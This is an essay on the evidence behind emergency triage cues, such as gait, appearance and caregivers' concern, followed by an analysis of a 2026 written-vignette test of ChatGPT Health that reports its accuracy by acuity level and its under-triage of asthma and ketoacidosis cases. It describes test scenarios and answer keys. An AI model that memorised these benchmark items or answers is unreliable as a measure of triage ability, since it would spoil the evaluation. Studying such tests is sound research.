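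A later Danish trial avoided this problem by using each method to guide the care of its own patients. *The Copenhagen Triage Algorithm is non-inferior to a traditional triage algorithm* (Hasselbalch, Pries-Heje and colleagues, 2019) compared two systems over 45,347 visits to two hospitals. A coin toss decided which hospital used which system in each period. The traditional system combined vital signs with the presenting complaint, much as in North Zealand. In the new system, vital signs gave a provisional level, which a nurse could raise by up to two levels or lower by one without giving a reason.

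About 3.4% of patients died within 30 days under either system. The new system had a slightly higher AUC for those deaths, 0.67 against 0.64, and put far fewer patients in orange (16% against 29%). But at the cut-off Hasselbalch and colleagues used, it flagged fewer of the patients who died, 44% against 52%. For deaths within two days, which are closer to what triage is for, the AUCs were 0.79 and 0.80. The trial supports giving nurses' judgement a larger role. It doesn't reproduce the phlebotomists' large advantage, though the nurses were adjusting a score based on vital signs, while the phlebotomists had only a look at the patient and perhaps a complaint to go on.

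Death within 30 days is also a poor measure of urgency. Someone with advanced cancer may look dreadful and die three weeks later without having needed a doctor within ten minutes, while someone with a kidney stone needs pain relief quickly but will almost certainly survive. A test can therefore predict these deaths better than triage does without being a good way to decide who is seen first. *Routine blood tests are associated with short term mortality* reports that eight standard blood tests, including albumin and creatinine, predicted 30-day deaths at the same Danish hospital with an AUC of 0.88, against 0.63 for formal triage.

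The presenting complaint looks much more useful when the outcome is admission to intensive care. In records of 632,196 contacts with five Danish emergency departments, the formal system flagged 79% of the patients who went to intensive care within 24 hours, while a version based on vital signs alone flagged 44%. The formal system uses the more urgent of two colours, one for vital signs and one for the complaint, so dropping the complaint can only lower a patient's level. Some loss of sensitivity was therefore inevitable, but this loss is large. The complaint's usefulness matters here because a vignette nearly always states it.

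Excluding minor injuries removed many of the patients who would have been easy to assess with either method. The study therefore compares the methods among people who were already fairly ill, and provides little evidence about how they would compare across a department's full case mix.

In the accompanying editorial, *Triage* (2019), Ellen Weber accepts most of these limits but still thinks the study should make hospitals reconsider. She notes that the study took place at one centre, used a triage system that few other countries use, and did not test whether raters agreed with each other. Her main complaint is that hospitals pick experienced nurses for triage and then tell them to follow an algorithm. She cites an earlier comparison in which nurses who triaged more informally under-triaged 8.3% of patients, against 13.5% with ESI and 11.2% with the Manchester system.

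This suggests that the phlebotomists in the Danish study did better than a set of rules that left nurses little room to use what they saw. Nobody asked the nurses for their own first impressions, so the study can't show that they would have done worse than the phlebotomists if they had also judged patients at a glance.

### A first impression against a statistical model

In a study at the university hospital in Bern, Switzerland, nurses' impressions predicted death in hospital less well than a statistical model did. For 8,607 emergency admissions, the nurse who first saw the patient used everything known on arrival to estimate the risk of dying in hospital on a scale from 1 to 10. These estimates had an AUC of 0.78. The model, which used age, blood pressure, oxygen, level of consciousness, circulation in the skin, broad diagnosis and a few other items, had an AUC of 0.92. When the researchers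 tried adding the nurse's estimate to the model, their procedure for selecting inputs excluded it.

The study's conditions made prediction easier for the model. The researchers built and tested it on patients from one hospital, all of them ill enough to be admitted. Some patients were also in obvious danger, since 39% of those who died had arrived on a ventilator, compared with 3% of those who survived. Even so, comparing this study with North Zealand shows that an impression did better than a system that reduces vital signs and a complaint to four colours, but worse than a model that used such data in full.

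Staff had to observe some of the Bern model's inputs. For example, they judge circulation by pressing on the skin and watching how long its colour takes to return. The nurse's overall impression added nothing once these findings had been recorded separately. Leaving out how the patient looked might therefore matter little in a vignette that includes these findings, but it could matter a lot in one that gives only a complaint and a pulse.

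### Whether the patient can walk

Gait is a much simpler cue than general appearance, and several teams have tested it by itself. In *Assessment of patient mobility improves the risk stratification of triage* (2021), triage staff in Basel, Switzerland, noted whether each of 2,523 patients had a stable, independent gait, and 880 did not. At ESI levels 1 to 3, patients without a stable, independent gait were less likely to survive 30 days than other patients at the same level. Patients who could walk normally had similar survival whatever their level.

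The Basel team counted a patient as impaired regardless of the cause or how long it had lasted. The invented man of 71 who came in on his daughter's arm would count, and so would someone who has used a wheelchair for thirty years or has just sprained an ankle. This may not matter much for predicting death in a large group, but it matters for triage. A man who climbed stairs on Sunday and can't today has probably become seriously ill in between, and the cue as the Basel team recorded it doesn't distinguish him from the others.

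Impaired walking also helps predict death beyond what vital signs show. Medical Algorithms' *Model of Nickel et al for impact of patient mobility* summarises a 2019 study by Nickel and colleagues, who used hospital data from Denmark, Switzerland and Uganda. They grouped patients by mobility and by the National Early Warning Score, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs. Among patients who scored below 3, in-hospital mortality was 0.4% with normal mobility and 1.4–3.1% with impaired mobility. Among those who scored 3 or more, it was 2.9–3.7% with normal mobility and 3.1–13.8% with impaired mobility. Patients with low scores and impaired mobility therefore had roughly the same risk as patients with higher scores and normal mobility. The wide range among patients with both higher scores and impaired mobility suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on the hospital and its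 patients.

A Ugandan hospital developed a very short triage score that includes the ability to walk. In *A fast emergency department triage score*, Riedel, Espejo and colleagues (2023) tested it on 8,278 patients in Basel. A patient gets one point for not being fully alert, one for being unable to walk to the treatment room without help, and one for an oxygen saturation below 94%. Of the 41 patients who died within 24 hours, 40 had at least one point. The score predicted those deaths better than ESI (AUC 0.92 against 0.84) but was slightly worse at predicting admission (0.73 against 0.76).

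This is an excellent result for so little effort, but triaging by the score alone would still be dangerous, because walking in is good evidence that a patient will survive the next day but much weaker evidence that the patient can wait. Two thirds of the patients scored zero, and of these, 1,101 were at ESI level 2 and ten at level 1. Riedel and colleagues point out that someone with acute chest pain, or weakness down one side of the body, might walk in and score zero but should be seen promptly. The one patient who scored zero and died within a day was a nursing home resident with sepsis who could still walk at triage but deteriorated within half an hour.

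*Both acuity and long term prognosis are important Emergency Department metrics* (2023) also separates the two. In 2,422 Basel patients, a four-step scale from stable gait to bedridden predicted deaths over the following year better than ESI did. A cue that predicts death over a whole year probably reflects frailty as much as the problem that brought the patient in.

In their catalogue of first impressions from Linz, Austria, Tschoellitsch and colleagues used urgency as one outcome. They found that, after age, the ability to walk was the most important clinical feature for predicting which patients fell into the two most urgent Manchester categories. But they counted patients as unable to walk if an ambulance crew brought them in on a chair or stretcher, which was 46% of the sample, and some of those patients could surely have walked. The nurses who assigned the categories also watched the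 patients arrive, so walking may have predicted urgency partly because nurses took it into account. The finding is evidence that walking affects triage, but it doesn't show that nurses should use it.

### What a cue adds to the text already given

A cue can predict death strongly and still make no difference to a written test. If the text already gives the reader the same information in another form, leaving out the cue costs nothing. The quantity that matters is its incremental value, which one can write as

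G(c) = A(text + c) − A(text)

where A is the share of patients whom the best possible reader would put at the correct acuity level. G cannot be negative for such a reader, who is free to ignore a useless cue, though a real model or nurse could be misled by one. It is also zero for any patient whose level would stay the same. A patient who has stopped breathing is at ESI level 1 whether or not the text mentions a grey face.

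A large Taiwanese study found that poor mobility predicted death less strongly once other information was taken into account. Chien, Chaou and colleagues (2022), in *Using mobility status as a frailty indicator to improve the accuracy*, analysed 265,219 adult visits to one hospital. Nurses had recorded mobility on a fall-risk form for a little under half of these visits. The study classed patients as frail if they had, for example, an unsteady gait, a walking aid or weak legs. The odds of dying in hospital were 5.7 times as high for frail patients as for others, and 2.2 times as high after adjustment for age, sex, triage level and time of arrival.

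Age explains much of the drop. Only 4% of patients under 40 were frail, compared with 34% of those aged 85 or over. Frail patients are usually old, and a vignette almost always begins with the patient's age. In patients aged 65 and over, adding mobility to the triage level raised the AUC for death from 0.74 to 0.77, which Chien and colleagues describe as only a slight improvement. Age may also explain part of the results from Basel and North Zealand. The phlebotomists could see roughly how old each patient was, and the formal system did not use age, so part of their advantage may come from information that any vignette would include.

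However, a small change in AUC can hide a large change for a few people. The AUC averages over every pairing of a patient who died with one who survived, and the triage level already ranks most of these pairs correctly. If a cue is decisive for one patient in fifty, the average will barely change.

In another Basel study, *Physicians' Disease Severity Ratings are Non-Inferior to the Emergency Severity Index* (2020), Bingisser, Baerlocher and colleagues had a doctor at the front door answer the question "How ill does this patient look?" from 0 to 10. The doctor had a few seconds and could not take a history first. The researchers then converted the answers to five levels, the highest being "appearing extremely ill", and compared patients within each ESI level.

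At ESI level 2 there were 1,478 patients, of whom 51 are known to have died within 30 days. The doctors had rated 129 as looking extremely ill, and 20 of these died. Among the other 1,349, 31 died. Bayes' rule says how far the doctor's look should move an estimate of risk. With D for death within 30 days and c for "looks extremely ill",

odds(D | text, c) = odds(D | text) × P(c | D, text) / P(c | not D, text)

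The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, i.e. how much more common the look is among patients who die than among those who survive. Suppose the only text is "ESI level 2". Then:

- The odds of death before the look are 51 to 1,427, or 0.036, which is a risk of 3.5%.
- The look occurred in 20 of 51 patients who died (39%) and 109 of 1,427 who did not (7.6%), so the likelihood ratio is about 5.1.
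- The odds after the look are 0.036 × 5.1 ≈ 0.18, which is a risk of about 15.5%.

For a patient who does not look extremely ill, the risk falls to 2.3%. (This counts patients whom the researchers lost track of as survivors. Bingisser and colleagues leave them out and report 16.1% and 2.4%.)

A likelihood ratio of 5 is high for an observation that takes a few seconds, but a vignette contains much more than "ESI level 2". If it also gives the patient's age as 84, respiratory rate as 32 breaths a minute and oxygen saturation as 86%, these facts indicate a higher risk by themselves and partly explain why the patient looks so ill. With invented numbers, the risk based on the text might now be 12%, and looking this ill might be only 1.5 times as common among similar patients who die as among those who survive. Seeing the patient would then raise the estimate to 17%, an increase of 5 percentage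 points instead of the earlier 12, and the right acuity level would probably be the same either way.

Clinicians' impressions seem to overlap with the numbers in this way. *Exploiting the Features of Clinical Judgment to Improve Assessment of Disease Severity* looked for factors linked to such ratings for 517 Dutch emergency patients. Higher ratings were associated with a dry mouth and the look in a patient's eyes, but also with age, heart rate, breathing rate, blood gas results and the triage level itself. A full vignette would include several of these.

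A patient's appearance should add the most information when the rest of the text gives little. *Modification of the Emergency Severity Index Improves Mortality Prediction in Older Patients* covers people who come in with nonspecific complaints such as general weakness. Adding a doctor's first impression to ESI improved the prediction of death in this group, and the paper suggests that nurses consider level 2 for anyone who scores 9 or 10 for looking ill. A written test could therefore lose something important by leaving out appearance in a case such as "An 82-year-old feels weak."

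Appearance can also mislead in the same group. Bingisser and colleagues found that 17 of the 4,254 patients who looked fairly well died within 30 days, compared with 4 of the 2,456 at ESI levels 4 and 5. All 17 were older, and the researchers suspect that vague complaints such as dizziness or a fall hid how ill they were. Formal triage, which uses questions and measurements, had placed 13 of them at ESI level 3 or a more urgent level, so it identified a risk that the doctor at the door had missed.

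The figure of 5.1 may also understate how well appearance predicts death. The same team rated the patient's appearance and then assigned the ESI level, so a doctor alarmed by the patient's appearance may have assigned a more urgent level. The level would then already reflect some of the predictive value of appearance. The figure would also be too low if a striking appearance led to faster treatment that saved lives.

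### Putting a gait and a face into words

When a cue does add information, a test designer can try writing it into the vignette. This is easy for walking, because "cannot walk unaided" is only three words and two observers will usually agree on whether it is true.

Asmussen, Holme and colleagues (2024), in *Development and inter-rater reliability of a simple prehospital mobility score*, tested this with ambulance crews in Denmark and the Faroe Islands. Two paramedics with no training in the scale separately recorded how much help each of 251 patients had needed to get onto the trolley: none, a little, moderate or a lot. They chose the same answer for 80% of patients and were more than one step apart for only two, with a weighted kappa of 0.84. They agreed most often on "none". In a pilot, the paramedics had found it hardest to separate "a little" from "moderate". A vignette can avoid this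 problem by describing what happened, for example that two people had to lift the patient.

Leaving gait out of a hospital vignette is therefore hard to justify. Including it takes one short phrase and helps the reader less than mentioning pallor does, because noticing that someone arrived in a wheelchair takes little skill. The author should also state whether the difficulty walking is new, because readers would most want to know that.

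General appearance is much harder to put into words. When doctors and nurses in Basel rated how ill the same patient looked, their ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. This figure is not directly comparable with the paramedics' kappa, but it suggests that whether a patient "looks very ill" depends a good deal on who is looking.

One alternative is to describe the face itself. To find out which facial features people use to recognise sickness, Axelsson and colleagues (2018) made 16 healthy volunteers briefly ill by injecting them with a bacterial substance that sets off an immune response. They injected the same volunteers with a placebo on another occasion and photographed them both times. People with no special knowledge then judged from the photographs who was sick. According to the abstract, which Bownds (2018) reproduces on a blog, their judgements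 had an AUC of 0.62, which is only a little better than chance.

A second group of 60 people rated the same photographs for particular signs. They thought the sick volunteers looked more tired, with paler lips and skin, more swollen faces, drooping corners of the mouth, hanging eyelids, redder eyes and duller, patchier skin. These differences are small, and a nurse would not write most of them down.

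The modest AUC does not show that clinicians learn little from looking at real patients, because the volunteers had a mild, temporary illness and a still photograph of a face shows no gait, posture or effort of breathing. But other work on faces also finds limited accuracy. *Training Improves Avoidance of Natural Sick Faces* puts accuracy in recognising and avoiding sick faces at below 70%. *Human sickness detection is not dependent on cultural experience* found that Swedish, Mexican and Seri participants could all pick out sick faces, so the ability seems to be widespread. The photographs showed only 13 people, who all appeared White.

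Cramer, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of facial cues for acute illness*, reviewed this research and found 35 facial cues in 13 studies. Most of the cues appear in only one study, and none has a standard definition. Only one study included patients of mixed ethnicity, which is a serious gap because many of the cues concern paleness and redness.

Some of the cues cannot be conveyed in a short description. One study in the review linked heart attacks to a lowered brow, pressed lips, parted lips and a head turned to the left. In another, ward patients who later needed intensive care made fewer facial expressions per minute than other patients, but more varied ones. The phrase "looks unwell" does not convey that pattern. Adding photographs to scenarios, as the Australian study of triage nurses did, or giving images to a model avoids having to describe a face in words, but a still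 image cannot show how often a patient makes facial expressions or how varied they are.

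## What parents and other companions report

A parent, partner or carer often knows how a patient's face normally looks, which a photograph does not show, and the nurse can ask them. The largest body of data on how useful such answers are comes from Melbourne, where hospital staff repeatedly asked parents one question and recorded their answers.

### One question, asked 189,708 times

In 2020, after several critical incidents, the health service Monash Health told staff in its emergency department and children's wards to ask the accompanying adult, "Are you worried your child is getting worse?" Mills, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *When a parent is worried that their child is getting worse, listen!* that staff were to ask this before every set of vital signs taken after triage. The question is about deterioration, not worry in general, because nearly every parent in an emergency department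 is worried. If the adult said yes, staff asked what had changed and what the concern was. Hoffman reports in *Is a parent's instinct more powerful than objective metrics?* that a nurse and a doctor then reviewed any concern about deterioration within half an hour.

Over 26 months, 73,845 presentations were eligible for the study, and 24,239 of these had at least one recorded answer. Of the 189,708 answers, 4.7% expressed concern. Because staff recorded nearly eight answers per child on average, the share of children whose caregiver expressed concern at least once was higher, at 19.5%. The table gives the outcomes listed by Mills and colleagues and in *Are You Worried Your Child Is Getting Worse?*, a review on Don't Forget the Bubbles, a website for clinicians who treat children.

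| Outcome | Concern at least once | No concern | Odds ratio | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 6.9% | 1.8% | 4.04 | 1.72 |
| Mechanical ventilation | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.60 | 1.85 |
| Death during admission | 0.1% | 0.02% | – | 1.02 |

The adjusted ratios allow for age, sex, social background, how the child arrived, triage category and abnormal vital signs. The 95% confidence interval is 1.40 to 2.11 for intensive care and 0.18 to 5.81 for death. The interval for death is too wide to show anything, since the percentages imply only about nine deaths.

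Monash University's *Research finds a parent's intuition for their child's health* quotes Mills as saying that children of worried parents were around four times more likely to need intensive care. That figure is unadjusted, and much of it reflects illness that staff could already see or measure. If a child's other information implied a 3% risk of intensive care, a parent's concern would raise the estimate to about 5% using the adjusted ratio.

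The adjusted ratio is therefore more useful for a written test. It may still be too high, because it does not account for chronic illness, which a vignette would often mention. It could also be too low, because some vital signs became abnormal only after the parent had spoken, and adjusting for those could hide some of the value of an early warning.

Caregiver concern had a stronger adjusted association with intensive care than any single abnormal vital sign. HealthDay's *Caregiver concern can be key to identifying critical illness in hospitalized children* (2025) gives odds ratios for the vital signs from 1.12 for heart rate to 1.26 for breathing rate. Mills and colleagues suggest that parents might even be more effective than systems that rely solely on vital signs, but this comparison doesn't establish that. Each ratio measures what one vital sign adds after adjusting for the others and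 the triage category, whereas a hospital's warning system uses the vital signs together.

Parents sometimes noticed a problem before vital signs were abnormal, but usually they did not. Of the 1,898 cases with both a recorded concern and an abnormal vital sign, the concern came first in 19%, by a median of 7.3 hours. That is about 360 cases, or 1.5% of the presentations with a recorded answer. In those cases, a warning that early could matter a great deal for a child with sepsis.

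### How far the result applies at triage

Staff asked the question repeatedly after triage, often on a ward, whereas a triage nurse gets one answer from a parent who has just arrived. A parent who has been in hospital since the morning can compare the child's condition with how it was a few hours ago, and may also have noticed that the staff look worried.

Two thirds of eligible presentations had no recorded answer. Don't Forget the Bubbles points out that nobody knows how often staff skipped the question. If staff asked more often when a child looked ill or a parent looked anxious, the recorded answers would not represent all eligible presentations.

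The study also shows only an association. The hospital acted on the answers, much as staff in North Zealand acted on the nurses' triage levels. Here, that could bias the association in either direction, because a prompt review might lead to a child's admission to intensive care or prevent it.

An earlier result gives another reason for caution. Hoffman describes a study in primary care in which children were more likely to have a serious bacterial infection if a parent felt that "this illness is different". When researchers repeated the study in a specialist hospital's emergency department, they did not find the link. Perhaps most parents who go to such a department already think the illness is different, so their answer doesn't help identify which children have a serious infection.

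One can also treat the Melbourne answers as a test that predicts admission to intensive care. The percentages in the table imply that about 680 of the 24,239 children, or 2.8%, were admitted. Parents had expressed concern about roughly 48% of these children and 19% of the others. The likelihood ratio is about 2.6 for concern and 0.52 / 0.81, or about 0.64, for its absence. The risk was therefore 1.8% for children whose parents never expressed concern, compared with 2.8% overall, which is some reassurance but not much.

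### What a companion knows

Monash Health's *Trust the parents* describes Ollie, a premature baby whose mother brought him in because she had a "bad feeling". He had a runny nose, was feeding less and seemed slightly unwell. Soon after they arrived, he went into respiratory failure and needed extensive resuscitation. Hospitals tend to publicise cases in which the parent was right, so the story can't show how often such feelings are correct. It does show what a vignette could lose by leaving out the mother's remark, since the remaining details describe a baby with a cold.

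She had the advantage of knowing what he was usually like. Adults who cannot describe their own state also depend on companions for this knowledge. *Paramedic assessment of pain in the cognitively impaired adult patient* advises ambulance crews to ask family, friends or carers about changes in behaviour or daily activities that may point to pain. If a man with dementia is silent, his wife can tell a crew who have never met him whether this is unusual, and she may also know when he stopped talking.

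Companions also describe how symptoms developed over time, as the daughter did in the invented case, and they may have seen an event that the patient cannot remember. *Avoiding Misdiagnosis in Patients with Neurological Emergencies* notes that diagnosing a seizure or a transient ischaemic attack (a brief stroke-like episode) often depends entirely on an account of something the doctor did not see.

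### Evidence from adults

*Patient or caregiver concerns for clinical deterioration are associated with critical illness* (Park, Crabtree and colleagues, 2026) later extended the Melbourne question to people aged 65 and over, analysing 32,962 of their emergency presentations at Monash Health. Staff had recorded a concern in 4,242 of these presentations. After adjustment, the odds of admission to intensive care were 1.21 times as high with a concern as without one (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.43), and the odds of dying in hospital were 1.44 times as high (1.23 to 1.69).

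The link with intensive care admission is weaker than in children, but admission is also a worse measure of illness at this age. In the same data, older patients were less likely to be admitted to intensive care and more likely to die, probably in part because doctors do not offer it to everyone who is dying. The study also combines patients' answers with caregivers', so it cannot show what a companion adds to what the patient says.

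A British study of blackouts separates the two. Wardrope, Ferrar and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of a Machine-Learning Clinical Decision Aid for the Differential Diagnosis*, gave questionnaires to 178 adults who had recently lost consciousness and, where possible, to someone who had seen it happen. Two experts decided the cause at least six months later without seeing the questionnaires. It was a faint in 134 patients, an epileptic seizure in 32 and a functional seizure in 12. (A functional seizure can resemble an epileptic one but does not come from epileptic activity in the brain.)

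The witnesses' answers were more informative than the patients'. Witnesses reported violent shaking of the arms or legs for 55% of patients with epilepsy and 9% of those who had fainted, a likelihood ratio of about 6. Feeling very confused afterwards, the most sensitive sign of epilepsy in the patients' own answers, has a ratio of only 1.7. But only 46 patients had a witness who took part, and the ratio of 6 is based on reports of shaking in just six patients with epilepsy and three who had fainted.

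A statistical model that used only patients' answers identified the correct cause, out of three, for 80.8% of 78 new patients, but diagnosing a faint in every patient would have been right for 74%. A model that also used witnesses' answers was right for 88.9%, but it only had to separate faints from epilepsy. Wardrope and colleagues had no new patients to test it on and call the result exploratory. They also excluded anyone who could not fill in a questionnaire alone, so the study leaves out the people for whom a companion matters most.

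These findings concern diagnosis, and two patients with different diagnoses may need the same acuity level. The low number of witnesses still matters for triage, however. No witness completed the questionnaire for three quarters of these patients, so a vignette set that includes a clear bystander description of every blackout would be easier than real triage.

### Companions who are wrong

Witnesses make many mistakes even under good conditions. Noble, Lane and colleagues (2026), in *Do witnesses of functional/dissociative seizures recall them accurately?*, showed 300 British adults a nearly seven-minute video of a woman having a functional seizure. After nine minutes of unrelated tasks, about the time an ambulance takes to arrive, half of them answered 15 questions about the video. They got 67% right, judged against the consensus of five neurologists. Across all participants, accuracy was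 59% for those asked after two weeks and 53% for those asked after seven.

Viewers were less accurate about some of the details that help to identify a functional seizure. Straight after watching, only 59% correctly reported whether the woman's head had moved from side to side, and 45% whether her limbs had moved out of time with each other. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.16 at two weeks and 0.33 at seven. A real witness may be more frightened than someone watching a stranger on a screen, and it is unclear whether fear would help or harm their memory.

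Noble and colleagues tested honest strangers with nothing at stake, but a companion at triage may have reasons to distort the account. A husband who thinks his wife makes a fuss may play down her pain, and a son who has waited three hours may make his father's breathlessness sound worse than it is. Other companions don't recognise the symptoms they see. *The role of healthcare providers and caregivers in monitoring critically ill children*, a study from Malawi, warns that caregivers with little medical knowledge may be slow to report breathing difficulty or convulsions.

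That danger may depend on how staff involve them. In *Feasibility of Family-Assisted Severity of Illness Monitoring for Hospitalized Children*, caregivers in a low-income setting rated how ill children were. Their ratings matched professionals' in 87% of assessments in one stage of the study and 94% in the other. The caregiver's rating had reached the highest alert level for all six children who died within two days of admission. Six is a small number, but asking parents for a structured rating helps them more than waiting for them to speak up.

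A companion can also mislead by answering for the patient, because the nurse may end up with less information even if every answer is true. If a daughter replies to every question, the nurse does not hear that her father is too breathless to finish a sentence, or that he is confused about what year it is. With her there, he may also be unwilling to say how much he drinks.

### How nurses decide whom to believe

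In *Passing the audition*, Edwards and Sines filmed 38 triage encounters with 14 nurses in two emergency departments. At the end of the shift they played each film back to the nurse, stopped it after every question or comment, and asked what the nurse had been thinking. The nurses had judged the speaker as well as the symptoms. They considered whether the distress fitted the apparent problem, how people were dressed, what they had done before coming in and how long they had waited.

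One mother did well on these criteria. She had put ice on her son's injury, given him paracetamol regularly and waited a day to see if it improved, and the nurse thought she sounded "terribly sensible". Another nurse noticed that a six-year-old had limped into the room but hopped out of it, and believed the child had a limp but doubted that the child needed to hop.

These rules may be reasonable for minor injuries, which is roughly where Edwards and Sines observed them, since their study excluded patients who were confused, acutely ill or distressed. For other illnesses, the rules could be dangerous. Ollie's mother had a feeling she could not explain and a baby with mild symptoms, so by these criteria she might have seemed less credible than the mother with the ice. Edwards and Sines showed that nurses weigh a companion's credibility, but did not check whether the people the nurses believed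 were more often right.

The nurses could change their minds. One first thought that a woman with a dental problem was taking advantage of the department. The nurse came to see the visit as legitimate after learning that the woman had already had a tooth out, had a dental appointment and was in severe pain.

### A companion's sentence in a vignette

Readers of a text-only vignette cannot ask a parent or other companion what has changed. Don't Forget the Bubbles opens with an illustrative case of a two-year-old whose triage note includes the words "Mum worried — child not herself". When the doctor talks to the mother, she leans forward and says that her daughter is never like this and that she feels something bad is going to happen. Someone who reads only the note learns that the mother is worried, but misses her tone and her comparison with how her daughter usually behaves.

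A vignette's wording also suggests how seriously to take the mother's concern. "Her mother is concerned", "her mother has never seen her like this" and "her anxious mother insists that something is wrong" could all describe the same conversation, but the second suggests that the reader should listen to the mother and the third that the reader should discount what she says. A nurse would have to make that judgment from the mother herself.

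A vignette's author decides whether a companion's reassurance is evidence at all. Among real patients, its likelihood ratio depends on how often companions reassure nurses about people who are seriously ill. The Melbourne figure of 0.64 for parents who never expressed concern is a rough guide. In a set of vignettes, the ratio depends on where the author puts the remark. If it appears equally often in urgent and non-urgent cases, the ratio is 1 and the remark doesn't help to judge urgency. If it appears only in urgent cases, as a trap, it becomes a sign of urgency, and a model that has learned the habits of exam writers could score well by raising the urgency level whenever a relative says not to worry.

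A vignette with a reassuring relative, like some of the ChatGPT Health vignettes, can therefore reveal a real fault if the other facts determine the triage level and the model changes its answer anyway. The result is harder to interpret in a borderline case. Suppose the other facts imply a 20% risk of serious illness. A reassuring remark with a likelihood ratio of 0.64 would lower that risk to about 14%, so a reader who became slightly less worried would be reasoning correctly, even if changing the triage level was wrong according to the answer key.

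Taking cases from hospital notes would avoid invented remarks but leave out many real ones. In *Patients', Relatives' and Healthcare Professionals' Experiences and Perceptions of Raising Concerns*, only one of 12 hospital patients who had deteriorated badly had a relative's concern recorded in their notes. Some of the other relatives may not have said anything, but a model reading such notes can't distinguish a concern that went unrecorded from one that was never raised.

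A better vignette would use a companion's actual words from a recorded encounter and, like Peabody's staged cases, hold back further answers at first. This also matters for home use. A mother who types her child's symptoms into a chatbot is both the companion and the only source, and the chatbot has to ask her, unprompted, what has changed since that morning.

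## The 2026 vignette test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT meant for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Two days later, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai began testing it on written cases, using a prompt that gave it no chance to ask questions. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. The figure is correct as a count of answers, but all the emergencies were cases of just two illnesses, and most of the errors came from one of them.

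### Thirty scenarios and 960 answers

The team wrote 30 scenarios covering 21 areas of medicine and made two versions of each. One gave only symptoms and history, while the other added objective data such as vital signs, examination findings and laboratory results. Each of these 60 vignettes then had 16 variants, which combined four changes:

- the patient was Black, or the text did not mention race;
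- the patient was a man or a woman;
- a relative or friend played down the symptoms, or nobody did;
- something such as a lack of insurance or transport made care hard to reach, or nothing did.

That makes 960 prompts, and the team entered each one in a new conversation between January 9 and 11. According to the study's log, ChatGPT Health was running on GPT-5 mini, with thinking turned on. It had to choose one of four levels:

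- **A.** Monitor at home.
- **B.** See a doctor in the next few weeks.
- **C.** See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.
- **D.** Go to the emergency room now.

The prompt was written in the patient's voice but set exam-like rules. ChatGPT Health had to use only the information in the message, explain itself in at most 150 words, choose a single letter and state its confidence as a percentage. If it would normally have asked a question first, it had to choose anyway.

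Three physicians set the correct answers. Mount Sinai's press release *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes them as independent. They rated the cases independently of each other, but all three co-wrote the paper, and one, Ramaswamy, had compiled the guidelines they used. For each vignette they could choose one level or, if both were reasonable, two adjacent ones. Half the vignettes had a single correct level ("clear cases") and half had two ("edge cases").

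The three physicians agreed with a kappa of 0.90, far above the 0.46 to 0.49 that Gerdtz found when experienced Australian nurses rated written scenarios. The physicians worked from the same file of guidelines and could choose two levels when unsure, which should raise agreement. The 0.90 is good evidence that they applied the guidelines in the same way, but weaker evidence that other doctors would give the same answers.

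### One released vignette

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reprints most of one emergency vignette. A 23-year-old man with type 1 diabetes writes, "Today I've felt very thirsty and have been urinating a lot." The correct answer is D because he is developing diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic.

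| Kind of cue | What the vignette contains |
|---|---|
| Observed cue, put into words | He is not confused |
| Companion report | None here, though half the variants add a remark that plays down the symptoms |
| Elicited | Type 1 diabetes, nausea, mild stomach discomfort, no fever, can keep down sips of water |
| Measurements | Heart rate 104, breathing rate 20, oxygen saturation 98%, glucose 320 mg/dL, raised ketones, venous pH 7.31 and others |
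| Change over time | Symptoms today, but no earlier readings |

A nurse might also notice the deep breathing or fruity breath of ketoacidosis. The patient himself reports that he is not confused, which a confused patient might also do.

Neither version closely matches what such a man would know at home. The version with objective data gives his blood pH, which he would be unlikely to know unless someone had already examined him and sent his blood to a laboratory. The other version leaves out his glucose, which, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out, a patient with established type 1 diabetes would have readily available.

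### Accuracy at each level

The table shows the results for the clear cases, which Ramaswamy and colleagues give in their supplement.

| Correct level | Scenarios | Answers | Correct | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, monitor at home | 4 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B, doctor within weeks | 4 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C, doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
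| D, emergency room | 2 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

This settles a disagreement in the news coverage about two figures in the abstract. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that the most dangerous failures were at the extremes, "non-urgent presentations (35%) and emergency conditions (48%)". Both figures are accuracy rates, so ChatGPT Health was wrong on 65% of the non-urgent answers and 52% of the emergency ones. But the sentence reads as if they were failure rates, and Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) accordingly presents the two groups as those in which the system was most error-prone.

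ChatGPT Health over-triaged level C cases in 35 of the 160 answers, each time sending a patient without an emergency to the emergency room, because D is the only level above C. Healthcare Brew (2026) reports the non-urgent figure correctly but wrongly adds that the chatbot sent nobody without an emergency to the emergency room.

Nearly three quarters of the over-triage at level A came from vignettes without objective data. ChatGPT Health over-triaged in 61 of 64 answers to those vignettes, compared with 22 of 64 when the data were included. One of the four scenarios was bright red rectal bleeding in a young adult, and ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor in 31 of 32 answers. This was an error under the answer key, but many people would want a chatbot that cannot examine them to err in that direction.

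About 96% of answers on the edge cases were in the accepted range, but that range was easier to hit because two of the four levels counted as correct. Twelve of the 15 edge scenarios had C and D as their accepted levels. These 12 include appendicitis and black stools in someone who regularly takes anti-inflammatory painkillers, so the invented man of 71 might well have been an edge case too. An answer that let these patients wait a day or two counted as correct and was not included in the 52%.

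### Two illnesses behind the 52%

Only two scenarios, an asthma attack and the early ketoacidosis above, had D as their single correct level. Each scenario had two versions, with 16 variants of each version, and ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of the resulting 64 cases.

| | With objective data | Symptoms and history only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 28 of 32 (87.5%) |
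| Ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 5 of 32 (15.6%) |

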